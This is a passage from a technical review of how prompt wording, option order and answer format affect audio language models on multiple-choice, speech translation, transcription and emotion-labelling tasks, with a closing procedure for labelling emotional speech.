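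The invented model that picks A when unsure is an extreme case. On a test of 100 questions, with a quarter of the correct answers in each position, it can answer 60 from the recording and picks A for the other 40. If the options are rotated so that each one appears in every position once, the model scores 70 per cent in all four rotations, but a different ten of its guesses are right each time. Accuracy therefore has a spread of zero, while the correctness rate is 0.6, the share of questions the model can answer from the recording.

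In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) found a more extreme case with real models. They altered recorded speech so that one property, such as pitch, volume or background noise, rose or fell during the clip. Five models had to answer "increase" or "decrease". The best, Kimi-Audio, averaged 51.8 per cent accuracy over all 21,600 clips, while human listeners were right 94.4 per cent of the time on a sample of them.

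Half the clips in each category had a rising property, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent. Several models nearly did this. Audio Flamingo 3 answered "increase" for 0.7 per cent of clips and Step-Audio 2 mini for 87.0 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash looked balanced overall, answering "increase" for 45.8 per cent of clips, but the share was only 2.1 per cent for clips with a changing echo and 85.7 per cent for those with changing distortion.

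Two general rewordings, one of which swapped the order of "increase" and "decrease", left the average accuracy of the four open models between 49.0 and 51.4 per cent, but some individual scores changed more. With the swapped order, Kimi-Audio's accuracy rose from 48.0 to 62.0 per cent on audio roughness and fell from 56.5 to 47.4 per cent on background noise.

Ryu and Yanaka also wrote questions for particular properties. These are Kimi-Audio's results on pitch, with "rise" and "upward" counted as "increase".

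| Question | "Increase" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the tone rise or fall over time?" | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| "Does the sound frequency change upward or downward over time?" | 5.7% | 50.4% |
| "Over time, does the frequency of the voice rise or decline?" | 40.1% | 51.5% |

Between the first and last questions, accuracy changed by 1.5 points, but the share of "increase" answers rose by 40 points, so at least 40 per cent of the clips must have received a different answer. With the last question, Kimi-Audio answered "increase" for about 42 per cent of the rising clips and 39 per cent of the falling ones, so the new wording produced more "increase" answers without making the model much better at telling the two apart.

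For volume, noise and roughness, a simple classifier could identify the direction of change from Kimi-Audio's last layer almost perfectly. Training only the output layer, which turns the final vector into token scores, raised accuracy to between 88 and 99 per cent. The model had the information but did not use it to choose its answer, and none of the rewordings Ryu and Yanaka tried fixed that.

### Whether newer models have outgrown the problem

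The music study describes newer models as "largely insensitive" to phrasing because of their stronger language models, but it tested phrasing only on older ones. It also compared open questions with label lists on the newer models, and some scores changed greatly. Adding the list lowered Music Flamingo's F1 score for naming instruments from 0.766 to 0.371 and raised Gemini 3's score for naming genres from 0.274 to 0.475. Because a list changes the request itself, these results don't refute the claim about phrasing, but they show that scores can still differ between the two formats even when the language model is strong.

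*PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of prompt sensitivity in 2026 models. It tested five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus, on the same 183 recordings with 30 prompts for naming the pitch of a single note. The prompts differ in wording, in how tightly they constrain the reply and in whether they ask for a note name, a number or a frequency. The paper reports that accuracy across the benchmark varied sharply with the notation or prompt format. Because some prompts change the request itself, this result shows sensitivity to the prompt as a whole and not necessarily to paraphrase.

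The main results table reports the best score among the notations, which makes the models look less dependent on the prompt than they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro still named only 14.9 per cent of single notes correctly, against 91.6 per cent for Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus. Because these are best scores, an unlucky choice of notation can't explain Gemini's low result.

Option order also still matters for some newer models. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested eight open models that handle sound and video, shuffling six answer options in three ways. On its misleading questions, shuffling changed accuracy by no more than two points for five of the models, but Qwen3-Omni's fell by 11.2 points to 37.0 per cent. The other models' stable accuracy is weak evidence that they are robust to option order, because between 75 and 95 per cent of the misleading questions never got a correct answer in any order, so accuracy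 had little room to fall.

The music study may be right about average scores when only the question changes, because López and colleagues found small effects of that kind even in 2025 models. Individual answers were less steady, with two phrasings of a question getting the same answer between 79 and 90 per cent of the time across their four models and three benchmarks. The evidence suggests that newer models are still sensitive to option order and answer format.

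### Shuffling the options and removing the audio

For four-option questions, a tester can rotate the options so that each one appears in every position once. This takes four runs, instead of the 24 needed to test every order, and stops an uneven answer key from favouring a model that prefers a particular position. A single random shuffle needs only one run, but it mostly changes which questions the model gets right by luck. Every model in a comparison should get the same orders.

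The results should include accuracy for each position of the correct answer (A, B, C and D) and the share of replies that chose each position. In the invented example, overall accuracy is 70 per cent, but it is 100 per cent when the correct answer is in A and 60 per cent when it is elsewhere. A consistency measure should compare the text of the chosen options, not their letters, because a model that keeps the same answer must change its letter when the options move. Keeping the options in each question to a similar length also removes length as a cue.

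A no-audio control shows how much of the score comes from the words alone. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) uses three conditions: the original text model, before its developers added audio; the finished audio model with only the question; and the finished audio model with both the question and the recording. The difference between the last two scores is what the recording adds. The study omits the recording instead of playing silence because silence is also an input and may affect the answer.

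The baseline without audio can be well above chance. López and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B only the questions and options from MMAU, and it got 48.3 per cent right, against 25.7 per cent for random choice. On MMAR it got 35.8 per cent, less than three points above chance. A score of 50 per cent on MMAR is therefore much better evidence that a model uses the audio than the same score on MMAU. *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical recordings, ran the control on three audio models and found that accuracy dropped substantially for each.

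Measuring how audio affects a model's choices requires comparing its answers with and without the audio, question by question, because overall accuracy can hide the effect. In *Don't CLAP* (2026), Qwen2-Audio chose which of two captions described a piece of music. It was right 64.4 per cent of the time without the music and 68.1 per cent with it. On questions about the lead instrument, the music mostly strengthened the choice the model would have made from the captions alone. When that choice was wrong, the model picked the right caption only 42 per cent of the time with the music, which is worse than guessing. On questions about timbre, accuracy was 68.2 per cent without the music and 63.9 per cent with it, but the two sets of choices were almost unrelated.

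The same control can show whether rewording a prompt changes how a model uses the sound or only what it guesses. The music study used three phrasings to ask MU-LLaMA who composed a piece, and repeated each with unrelated recordings. The F1 scores were 0.254, 0.215 and 0.331 with the right recordings and 0.250, 0.217 and 0.344 with the unrelated ones. Rewording the question changed MU-LLaMA's guesses, but the third phrasing's higher score is not evidence that it helped the model recognise composers, because the score was just as high with unrelated recordings.

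## Speech translation and transcription

A model can transcribe a recording, translate it or reply to the speaker, and often only the prompt indicates which the user wants. If the model does the wrong task, its score can fall sharply even though it recognized every word.

### One recording, three outputs

Suppose a traveller asks in German, "Wo fährt der Zug nach Bremen ab?" The table shows scores for three possible outputs, first as transcripts and then as English translations. Capitals and punctuation don't affect the scores.

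| Output | Word error rate as a transcript | BLEU as a translation |
|---|---|---|
| "Wo fährt der Zug nach Bremen ab?" | 0% | 0 |
| "Where does the train to Bremen leave from?" | 100% | 100 |
| "Please check the departure board." | 100% | 0 |

Scored as a transcript of the seven-word German sentence, the English translation matches only "Bremen" and has seven errors, six substituted words and one inserted word. The reply to the traveller also has seven errors, so an excellent translation and an unhelpful answer have the same word error rate. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words, and the German transcript shares only the word "Bremen" with the English reference.

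Ordinary scoring penalises added commentary less than compliance-aware scoring does. If a model puts "The transcription is" before the correct German transcript, the three extra words give a word error rate of 43 per cent. Compliance-aware scoring treats the same reply as empty, which raises the error rate to 100 per cent.

The instruction can raise the score of "Wo", "Where" or "Please" as the first word, and the rest of the output tends to be consistent with that word. The instruction has this effect only if training has connected it to the task.

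### Doing the wrong task

*Spoken question answering for visual queries* (2025) describes models trained only on transcription, which output a transcript even when instructed to answer the question in the recording. Peng and colleagues found a similar limitation when they asked Kimi-Audio and OSUM to translate. Both models consistently output transcripts or nonsense, and Kimi-Audio's training had not included speech translation. Failures like these are not prompt sensitivity, because the model does the same thing whatever the instruction.

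A model can also translate speech when asked to transcribe it. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) reports that SALMONN, when prompted to transcribe foreign speech, produced coherent English translations, such as "no longer works" for the French "ne marche plus". SALMONN had no explicit training on translation between these languages. The researchers found that the vectors passed to its language model represent meaning as well as sound, which helps explain why it translated.

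A more explicit instruction may help. In *OmniTag-LLM*, Farhadipour, Verdini and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on European Parliament recordings in five languages. An early version of their prompt asked for a verbatim transcript but did not name the output language. Nemotron-Omni-30B then wrote English for up to 45 or 46 per cent of the German and French clips, and MiniCPM-o-2.6 did so for 41 per cent of the Spanish ones. Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni did so for at most 3 per cent.

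To a person, "verbatim" rules out translation, so the early prompt was not really ambiguous. The researchers counted an output as English if it had at least three common English function words and fewer function words from the spoken language. This rule can miss very short outputs. When an English output is scored against a German transcript, nearly every word counts as an error, so if 45 per cent of the speech came out in English, the word error rate would be around 45 per cent even if the rest were transcribed perfectly.

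The final prompt told the models to use the spoken language and not to translate. Nemotron and MiniCPM still did much worse than the other models on non-English speech. Farhadipour and colleagues attribute this to the same failure, so the clearer instruction was at best a partial fix for these two models.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested a similar instruction on speech that switches between English and Yoruba within a sentence. With the original prompt, Qwen2-Audio's rate of prompt leakage, where text from the prompt appears in the transcript, was 33.7 per cent. An instruction not to translate cut this to 0.3 per cent, but the word error rate rose slightly, from 135.6 to 139.6 per cent. Since reducing the leakage did not make the transcripts more accurate, Qwen2-Audio's main difficulty was probably with the speech itself.

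The words in a recording can also cause a model to write in the wrong language. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemma wrote Russian text for 19.2 per cent of the English clips in one collection. A mention of "Saint Petersburg" in readings from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* triggered the error.

### Translating English speech into Chinese

Peng and colleagues report the most detailed results on how prompt wording affects speech translation. They tested their usual seven prompts on the English-to-Chinese test set of CoVoST2, a collection of short recordings with written translations. The BLEU scores below count invalid outputs as empty. At least 99.6 per cent of SALMONN's outputs were valid with every prompt.

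| Prompt | Qwen2-Audio, valid | Qwen2-Audio, BLEU | Qwen2.5-Omni, valid | Qwen2.5-Omni, BLEU | SALMONN, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95.10% | 37.76 | 99.48% | 45.28 | 34.53 |
| Full stop for colon | 92.79% | 36.68 | 99.42% | 45.22 | 34.51 |
| Short paraphrase | 63.14% | 20.81 | 95.54% | 42.46 | 34.36 |
| Medium paraphrase | 95.90% | 37.72 | 99.61% | 45.01 | 34.41 |
| Long paraphrase | 94.55% | 36.98 | 94.56% | 43.18 | 33.87 |
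| Lower case | 92.33% | 36.63 | 99.43% | 44.49 | 34.49 |
| Capitals | 91.70% | 35.96 | 98.69% | 43.64 | 34.35 |

SALMONN's score varied by less than 0.7 points, which agrees with the finding in *AHAMask* that its translations were comparatively stable under rewording. Qwen2.5-Omni's score varied by less than three points. Capitals in the prompt barely affected its translations, although they ruined its gender recognition and transcripts, so a test on one task is weak evidence of how the model handles capitals on another.

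The only severe drop was Qwen2-Audio's with the short paraphrase, "Do S2TT to zh, only output the translated text:". "S2TT" stands for speech-to-text translation, and "zh" is the code for Chinese. As with "Do SER" for emotion, the drop may reflect unfamiliar jargon more than sensitivity to a plain rewording.

Most of that 17-point drop came from invalid outputs. Even if the valid translations had been as good as with the default prompt, the larger share of empty outputs would have lowered the score to about 25 if BLEU were averaged over clips, which accounts for three quarters of the drop. BLEU is more often computed over the whole test set, with a penalty if the combined output is too short. That method would give about 22 and account for roughly nine tenths of the drop. The valid translations were therefore probably somewhat worse as well, but far less so than the score of 20.81 suggests.

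An invalid output can still contain a good translation. Peng and colleagues identified invalid outputs by searching for particular opening phrases and then checking the output against the correct translation. A Chinese translation with an unwanted introduction therefore gets the same score as a translation in the wrong language, although a user could easily delete the introduction.

*ISA-Bench* can instead penalise a model for giving only the translation. For its tests of wording, Li and colleagues require each translation to begin with "The translation is:", whereas the prompt used by Peng and colleagues asked for the translation alone. This difference may help explain why the two papers disagree about Qwen2.5-Omni. The main results in *ISA-Bench* are averaged over tasks, so they don't show how much wording affected translation alone. GPT-4o-Audio's added commentary would also lower its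 score even when the translation was good.

Detailed prompts meant to suppress commentary may reduce audio quality. *UniSS* (2025), a study of speech-to-speech translation, reports that detailed instructions to output only the translated speech often made Qwen2.5-Omni's audio worse, but it gives no measurements of this effect.

A second experiment by Peng and colleagues also shows how hard it can be to separate a prompt's effect from the effect of the scoring method. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 39.33 BLEU with its official translation prompt, which includes a worked example and asks for the answer between tags. This was six points below its score with the short default prompt. But Peng and colleagues scored the whole output as the answer, so any tags in it would have lowered the score even if the translation was good.

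### Removing the instruction

*AHAMask* ran three models on the same test set with and without a translation instruction.

| Model | BLEU with instruction | BLEU without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 34.48 | 15.14 |
| Qwen2-Audio, instruction-tuned | 37.30 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-Audio, base | 45.00 | 0.21 |

These drops are much larger than most of those from rewording, but removing the instruction is not a small change. Without it, the prompt contains no request for a translation and no mention of Chinese. An English transcript would be a reasonable output, and it would score close to zero against a Chinese reference, so the near-zero scores are not evidence of brittleness.

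SALMONN's score of 15.14 is harder to explain. It is too high for a model that only transcribed the English, so SALMONN must have output Chinese for a good share of the clips. Yet when given no instruction, it also transcribed clean audiobook speech with a word error rate of 12 per cent, so it can't have translated most of those recordings. Its default task seems to depend on the recording, perhaps because it learned to associate certain kinds of recording with certain tasks.

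### Capitals and long instructions in transcription

Wording had a much larger effect on transcription than on translation. The table gives word error rates from Peng and colleagues on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. Invalid outputs again count as empty.

| Prompt | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | SALMONN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.89% | 4.61% | 2.21% |
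| Full stop for colon | 8.86% | 4.48% | 2.22% |
| Short paraphrase | 10.30% | 3.77% | 2.58% |
| Medium paraphrase | 22.21% | 5.64% | 2.22% |
| Long paraphrase | 72.20% | 3.27% | 2.35% |
| Lower case | 5.33% | 3.92% | 2.18% |
| Capitals | 3.75% | 48.48% | 4.72% |

The long paraphrase, "Accurately transcribe every word spoken in the supplied recording, only output the transcription:", was Qwen2-Audio's worst prompt and Qwen2.5-Omni's best. The prompt in capitals was Qwen2-Audio's best and Qwen2.5-Omni's worst. A prompt that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for another, even one from the same developer.

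Replacing the prompt's final colon with a full stop nearly doubled Qwen2-Audio's error rate. Few people would notice this edit, and it doesn't change the request, so the result is better evidence of brittleness than most of the translation results. About three of the four extra percentage points came from a rise in invalid outputs, from 1.4 to 4.5 per cent.

Invalid outputs, which made up 71 per cent of the total, also accounted for most of Qwen2-Audio's 72.20 per cent word error rate with the long paraphrase. Each counts as 100 per cent errors, so they contributed about 71 points if they were spread evenly over short and long recordings. The valid transcripts would then have had a word error rate of about 4 per cent, close to the rate with the default prompt.

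The same calculation gives a different result for Qwen2.5-Omni with capitals. About 31 per cent of its outputs were invalid, and the word error rate among the valid ones was around 25 per cent. Some of the outputs counted as valid may not have been transcripts, because the validity check mainly detects inserted words. It can miss a short reply to the speaker, which is scored mostly as substituted and missing words.

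The 12 per cent that *AHAMask* reports for SALMONN with capitals is well above the figure in this table. The paper does not say whether this result comes from LibriSpeech's clean recordings, where the ordinary instruction gave 2.10 per cent, or the harder ones, where it gave 4.95 per cent. Peng and colleagues found a smaller effect on the harder set too, a rise from 5.27 to 7.15 per cent.

Different scoring could explain this gap, as could differences in the prompts or software. Capitals sometimes made SALMONN repeat itself, and a repetitive output can contain several times as many errors as the recording has words. Peng and colleagues would normally treat such an output as empty, which limits its error rate to 100 per cent. With capitals, 3.2 per cent of SALMONN's outputs on the clean set were invalid. If those outputs had an average error rate of about 310 per cent and the rest were normal,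 the ordinary word error rate would be 12 per cent. The two papers may therefore have observed the same behaviour.

In *AHAMask*, longer instructions usually worsened SALMONN's performance, sometimes drastically in transcription, but the long paraphrase in the table above hardly affected it. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the drop, and it also matters which words are added.

### Fixed and varied prompts in other languages

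*MCIF* (Papi, Züfle and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares a fixed prompt with varied ones. It uses English conference talks and covers transcription as well as translation into German, Italian and Chinese. The prompts are written in the output language. One version uses the same prompt for every item of a task, while the other picks at random from ten prompts, including the fixed one.

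Ola, a model that handles sound and video, showed the clearest sign of task confusion. Its word error rates, apparently with fixed and varied prompts respectively, were 6.6 and 14.0 per cent on full talks, and 98.8 and 104.1 per cent on segments of about 16 seconds. Papi and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that Ola often described the speaker's slides instead of transcribing the speech. Better wording might help, but the length of the recording also mattered, since the fixed prompt had the same problem on short segments.

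The increase from 6.6 to 14.0 per cent on full talks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the benchmark has only 21 talks. If the talks were equally long, a complete failure to transcribe one would add more than four points. Two such failures, from chance pairings of talk and prompt, could account for the whole increase. Running all ten prompts on every talk would show whether particular wordings cause the failures.

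### Spelling errors in text translation prompts

The best evidence on how badly written prompts affect translation comes from text models. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna et al., 2026) tested six text models on 500 passages in each of three language pairs: Czech to Ukrainian, English to German and English to Chinese. The study added several kinds of simulated errors to four prompts and left the text to be translated unchanged.

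Spelling errors in the prompt lowered translation scores, while simplified phrases of the kind a learner might write did little harm. The correlation between a prompt's similarity to the original and translation quality was 0.75 for phonetic misspellings, such as "Tranzlate thees", and 0.49 for common spelling errors, but only 0.18 for simplified phrases. A high correlation means that the scores fell steadily as errors accumulated, but it does not show how far they fell.

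The choice of starting prompt mattered more than most realistic errors, and the best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. GPT-4o-mini did well with a prompt divided by "###" headings, but the other models tended to copy parts of it into their output.

Lower scores usually came from added text, such as an introduction or a repeat of the source sentence, while the translations stayed much the same. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, because its lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Severe errors also made output in the wrong language more common, which automatic scoring can miss. For example, COMET, a trained metric the study used to measure quality, may give a high score to a Russian translation when the prompt asked for Ukrainian.

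Many models still translated after random changes made the instruction almost unreadable, because the two language names and the source text were intact. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that if a model fails at a task with a handful of prompts, rewording the prompt further is unlikely to help. Kimi-Audio's failure to translate speech fits this conclusion, but SALMONN's gender recognition does not, because one prompt in seven worked much better than the rest.

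## Emotion and sentiment labelling

People usually agree on whether a transcript is right, but they agree much less on whether a voice sounds sad or only tired, so it is harder to say when a changed emotion label is an error. Researchers often use these labels to train other models. If a prompt makes the labelling model favour "neutral", a classifier trained on its labels will learn to favour it too.

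### Working from a transcript or from the sound

A text model can label emotion from a transcript, but the words may not be enough. In *AHAMask*'s example, a crying woman says only "I know, I know", which doesn't show that she is sad. A developer can add a written description of the voice, such as its average pitch and loudness. The prompt is then the model's only source of information about the voice, and wording choices, such as "240 Hz" or "a high voice", may affect the label.

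An audio language model receives the recording itself, so its prompt doesn't have to describe the voice.

Researchers still use text prompts to label emotional speech, even though newer models accept sound. GPT-4o produced every label in *MELT* (2025), a multimodal emotion dataset, from structured text prompts. It had no direct access to the recordings and relied on knowledge from its training. The researchers then trained four speech models on the labels and tested them on several emotion datasets. These tests check whether the labels are useful for training, but not whether a different prompt would have changed them.

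### Why the correct answer is often disputed

A short clip may leave out the event that explains the speaker's tone, and listeners differ in how they interpret the clip. Dataset builders usually settle these disagreements by majority vote and keep a single label.

Suppose 60 per cent of listeners would call a clip sad and 40 per cent would call it neutral. A panel of three would label it "sad" with probability

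0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

so two separate panels would give it the same label only 54 per cent of the time. The official answer depends heavily on who happened to be on the panel.

When annotators are split between two emotion labels for a clip, a model may also give those labels similar scores, and a small change to the prompt can then reverse their order. Whether this raises or lowers measured accuracy depends on which label won the annotators' vote. This is a plausible reason to expect more label changes in emotion recognition than in, say, gender recognition, but confirming it would require the models' scores and the individual votes.

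The list of permitted labels adds to the problem. IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of acted conversations, has labels for nine emotions, but researchers commonly test on only four: happy, sad, angry and neutral. None of these fits a speaker who mainly sounds frustrated.

### ChatGPT as an annotator of emotional speech

The 2023 survey by Latif and colleagues cites one study on how prompt brittleness affects the labelling of emotional speech, by Latif, Usama and colleagues (2023), *Can Large Language Models Aid in Annotating Speech Emotional Data?*

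The study gave ChatGPT transcripts from IEMOCAP and varied the information that came with them:

- the transcript alone
- the transcript with the average pitch and energy of the voice
- the same with the speaker's gender
- all of these with 64 numerical codes, which a separate network had computed from the sound.

ChatGPT labelled the clips, given either no examples or ten labelled ones. The researchers then trained a speech classifier on ChatGPT's labels and compared it with one trained on human labels. They scored both by unweighted average recall, which averages the accuracy on each of the four emotions so that a common emotion doesn't dominate the score.

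Labels from transcripts alone produced a worse classifier than human labels did. Adding pitch and energy helped little, probably because women's voices tend to be higher in both. Adding the speaker's gender helped more. The ten examples also improved the results, and the codes apparently helped only in prompts with examples.

When the researchers trained a model on IEMOCAP and tested it on a second collection, it scored 45.4 per cent with human labels. With ChatGPT's labels, it scored 41.5 per cent when ChatGPT had labelled without the codes and 42.7 per cent when it had labelled with them. That gain of 1.2 points is about as large as the variation between repeated training runs, and it is hard to see how ChatGPT could have interpreted codes from a network it knew nothing about.

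None of these comparisons tests prompt brittleness, because pitch, gender and labelled examples are new information that might reasonably lead a person to change a label too. Latif and colleagues say they designed several prompts and tried others to improve the results, but they report no scores for different wordings of the same request. Under limitations, they write that ChatGPT is "known to be sensitive to prompt variability", but they give no measurement or reference. The survey therefore cites an unsupported statement as a finding.

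Their scoring method would also have made wording effects hard to see. A classifier can average out scattered labelling errors, so the labels from two prompts could differ on many clips and still produce similar classifiers. A systematic shift from "sad" to "neutral" would do more harm in a training set, because the classifier cannot average it out.

The study does show why people want to use models as annotators. Labelling IEMOCAP with ChatGPT cost about 30 US dollars, far less than human annotation. The score on the second collection rose to 48.1 per cent when the researchers added ChatGPT-labelled clips from the television series *Friends* to the human-labelled training data.

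### Personas, threats and step-by-step prompts

A later study, *On Prompt Sensitivity of ChatGPT in Affective Computing* (Amin and Schuller, 2024), did compare prompts, but on written text. It tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a 2023 model that newer ones have long since surpassed. The model labelled 1,000 tweets as positive or negative, 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, and 1,000 news headlines as sarcastic or not.

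The researchers tried 15 prompts at a temperature of 0, eight of which are shown in the table. Accuracy appears to cover only valid answers, those the software could read as one of the two labels.

| Prompt | Valid sentiment answers | Sentiment accuracy | Toxicity accuracy | Sarcasm accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 97.5% | 77.9% | 87.9% | 62.2% |
| Expert in the task | 98.8% | 77.2% | 87.6% | 72.1% |
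| Expert, with format rules | 99.7% | 78.4% | 87.6% | 63.2% |
| Expert in Python programming | 98.6% | 75.6% | 70.5% | 59.5% |
| Confused person who is guessing | 99.9% | 71.3% | 67.2% | 58.3% |
| Step by step | 89.6% | 80.2% | 80.7% | 64.9% |
| Step by step, "I will be fired" | 81.8% | 78.7% | 80.5% | 65.6% |
| Expert, step by step | 90.5% | 79.3% | 71.4% | 63.3% |

The expert persona raised accuracy on sarcasm by almost ten points, and invalid answers can explain little of that gain. Even if the basic prompt had mislabelled all 42 headlines that lacked a valid answer, leaving them out would have raised its accuracy only to 64.9 per cent.

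The persona's gain on sarcasm almost disappeared when the prompt also contained rules about the format of the answer. This is more surprising than the persona having some effect, because the rules have nothing to do with sarcasm. The same sentence about expertise made almost no difference to toxicity labels when it came before the basic request, but lowered accuracy by nine points when it came before the step-by-step request. Amin and Schuller reasonably call this hypersensitivity.

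The low scores for the confused persona are weaker evidence of brittleness. That prompt describes someone who is "just barely guessing", so a model that labels badly may be following its instructions. The Python persona is a better test. Its expertise is irrelevant to the task and should not lower accuracy, yet accuracy on toxicity fell by 17 points.

When a threat of dismissal was added to the step-by-step prompt, sentiment accuracy among valid answers was slightly higher than with the basic request, but almost one answer in five was invalid. Overall, 64 per cent of tweets received a valid, correct label with the threat, compared with 76 per cent with the basic request. The threat came with a demand to output only the label, which contradicted the earlier request for an analysis, so the conflicting instructions may have done more harm than the threat.

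The choice of prompt also determined whether ChatGPT outperformed an older method on the toxicity test. A small classifier trained on features from RoBERTa, an earlier language model, was 85.6 per cent accurate. ChatGPT was more accurate than this with the basic prompt but less accurate with every step-by-step prompt.

Amin and Schuller also tested temperatures from 0 to 1.5 with two of the prompts, labelling each text nine times at each setting. Accuracy was highest at 0.3 or below, and higher temperatures generally made it lower and more variable. This would be expected if sampling often replaces the most probable label with the second most probable. For example, if a model gives two labels probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at a temperature of 1, the second label's probability falls to 21 per cent at 0.3.

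The differences in the table all occurred at a temperature of 0, so sampling can't explain them. They all involved written texts and visible changes at least a sentence long, so they are only indirect evidence about audio models and no evidence about imperceptible changes.

### Emotion recognition from recordings

The best direct evidence from audio is that SALMONN's accuracy at labelling emotion varied by ten percentage points across Peng and colleagues' seven prompts. Every reply was in the requested format, so the best and worst prompts must have produced different labels for at least one clip in ten, and the true share could be much higher.

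A better prompt might not raise SALMONN's emotion recognition accuracy much. In *AHAMask*, its accuracy was about 70 per cent both with a written instruction and with attention heads chosen by training on labelled emotional speech. If that training barely helped, 70 per cent may be close to the model's limit on those labels. The limit could come from how well the model detects emotion in voices, from disputed labels, or from both.

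*ISA-Bench* (Li et al.) also reworded the emotion instruction. Every description variant required a single word from the same four emotions, so a changed label list can't explain the differences in their scores. The emotion scores appear only in charts, so it is hard to tell how much each edit mattered.

*ISA-Bench* provides limited evidence about emotional speech in general because its 1,241 emotion clips come from one of IEMOCAP's five sessions, which includes only two of the ten actors. A model's margins between "sad" and "neutral" could be narrower for these two voices than for others. For requests that combine emotion with other tasks, *ISA-Bench* uses 791 clips with transcripts of more than five words. This excludes short remarks like "I know, I know", where the voice matters most.

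### Whether people are brittle too

Changing the instructions can affect human annotators too. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and text models the same instructions, with the same edits, and compared how much their answers changed.

The study tested how five open models, from Falcon3-7B to Llama-3.3-70B, labelled emotion, irony, offensiveness and politeness in 9,329 written texts. Each model labelled every text 100 times under each prompt, at a temperature of 0.6. Human participants labelled about a tenth of the texts, for emotion and offensiveness only, with ten prompts for each task. Ten people labelled each text under each prompt. Each participant saw only one version of the instruction for a task, so that an earlier version couldn't influence their answers.

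The researchers measured change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answers to the original prompt and those to the edited one. If pₖ and qₖ are the shares of answers that chose label k under the two prompts, and mₖ is the average of pₖ and qₖ, the divergence is

D = ½ Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/mₖ)

It is 0 when each label has the same share in both sets of answers, and it grows as the shares differ more. The table gives the results for emotion, where the original prompt listed 13 labels. The last column shows whether a chi-squared test found a significant change in the human answers.

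| Edit to the prompt | Divergence, five models | Divergence, people | Significant for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" for "or" before the last label | 0.02–0.04 | 0.32 | No |
| Labels in a different order | 0.12–0.25 | 0.29 | No |
| Labels in capitals | 0.04–0.20 | 0.32 | No |
| Most labels misspelt, as in "feer" | 0.14–0.35 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Request to be careful | 0.04–0.09 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.09–0.22 | 0.31 | No |
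| Request for a justification | 0.11–0.23 | 0.32 | No |
| Definition of the task | 0.08–0.13 | 0.30 | No |
| Labels replaced by near-synonyms | 0.35–0.48 | 0.44 | Yes |

Most of the divergence between the human groups is probably due to chance, so their higher figures don't necessarily mean that people are less stable than the models. Suppose half of all people would label a text "joy" and half "fear". Two groups of ten would produce the same split only about 18 per cent of the time, even with identical instructions. The first row gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The human divergence there was 0.32, although hardly anyone would read "and" differently from "or" at the end of a list. The models' figures contain much less chance variation because they are based on 100 answers per text.

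Li, Papay and Klinger acknowledge the difference in sample size and rely more on how much the divergence varies from edit to edit. Its standard deviation over both tasks is 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. This is a better comparison, but chance can also hide small effects among the human answers. Drawing ten of each model's 100 answers at random and recalculating the divergence would help, as would having a second group of people label the texts with the original prompt.

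The paper concludes that changes to the set of labels affect both people and models, while misspellings and reversed label order affect people less. In its significance tests, however, misspelt labels did change people's emotion answers, and a reversed scale changed their offensiveness ratings. Their offensiveness ratings also changed with new rating scales, added definitions and a request for a confidence score, but not with capitals or misspelt labels.

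Some of these results may be false alarms. There were 18 tests at the 5 per cent level, so about one would come out significant even if no edit had any effect. Eight were significant, which is too many to dismiss, but the results for reversed order and the request to be careful were among the weakest. The tests also treat the texts as independent, although each participant labelled 20 of them. One unusually harsh rater could shift the results for all 20, which makes chance differences between groups look more significant than they are.

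### When a changed label is an error

The human results give a reasonable standard for judging some changes. The near-synonyms included "terror" for "fear" and "monotony" for "boredom", which differ slightly in meaning, and people changed their answers when given them. A similar shift in a model's answers shouldn't count as an error, because a model that didn't shift would have been ignoring the labels.

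Capital letters, by contrast, don't alter what the labels mean, and there was no clear sign that they changed people's answers. When they change a model's answer, nothing in the text being labelled explains the change, so it is a fault even if both answers are defensible.

Label order is a less clear case, because it may influence people too. Survey researchers have long known that the order of answer options can affect responses, and they treat this effect as a bias. If a model has the same bias, its label still depends on the order of the options, which is irrelevant.

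Giving a model several prompts is also different from asking several annotators. "The dog ran towards me" may suggest joy to someone who likes dogs and fear to someone who doesn't, and each of them might give the same label tomorrow. When a model changes its label after a punctuation edit, no such difference in experience explains the change. The experiment can't show how consistent individual people are, because nobody labelled the same text under two prompts.

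A stable model does not necessarily agree with people. Llama-3.3-70B was the most stable of the five models, but with the original prompt, its offensiveness ratings diverged more from the human ratings (0.59) than those of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did (0.52).

All of this concerns written text. Rewording the instructions may affect people differently when they hear a voice, and their answers could be more stable if the voice makes the emotion obvious. Playing the same clips to people and audio models, with the same set of reworded instructions, would test this.

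### A procedure for labelling

The following procedure works for transcripts and recordings. It takes more work than running one prompt once, but it shows which labels depend on the prompt's wording before anyone trains a model on them.

1. **Fix the labels first.** Define each one and decide what to do with unclear or mixed emotions. Give people and the model the same definitions. Li, Papay and Klinger found that human and model answers tended to be closer when both had the same prompt.
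2. **Have people label a pilot sample.** A few hundred clips from many speakers, with at least five listeners per clip, would be a sensible start. Keep the individual votes. If the model will see only transcripts, have a second group label the transcripts alone, so that missing information about the voice doesn't look like a prompt problem.
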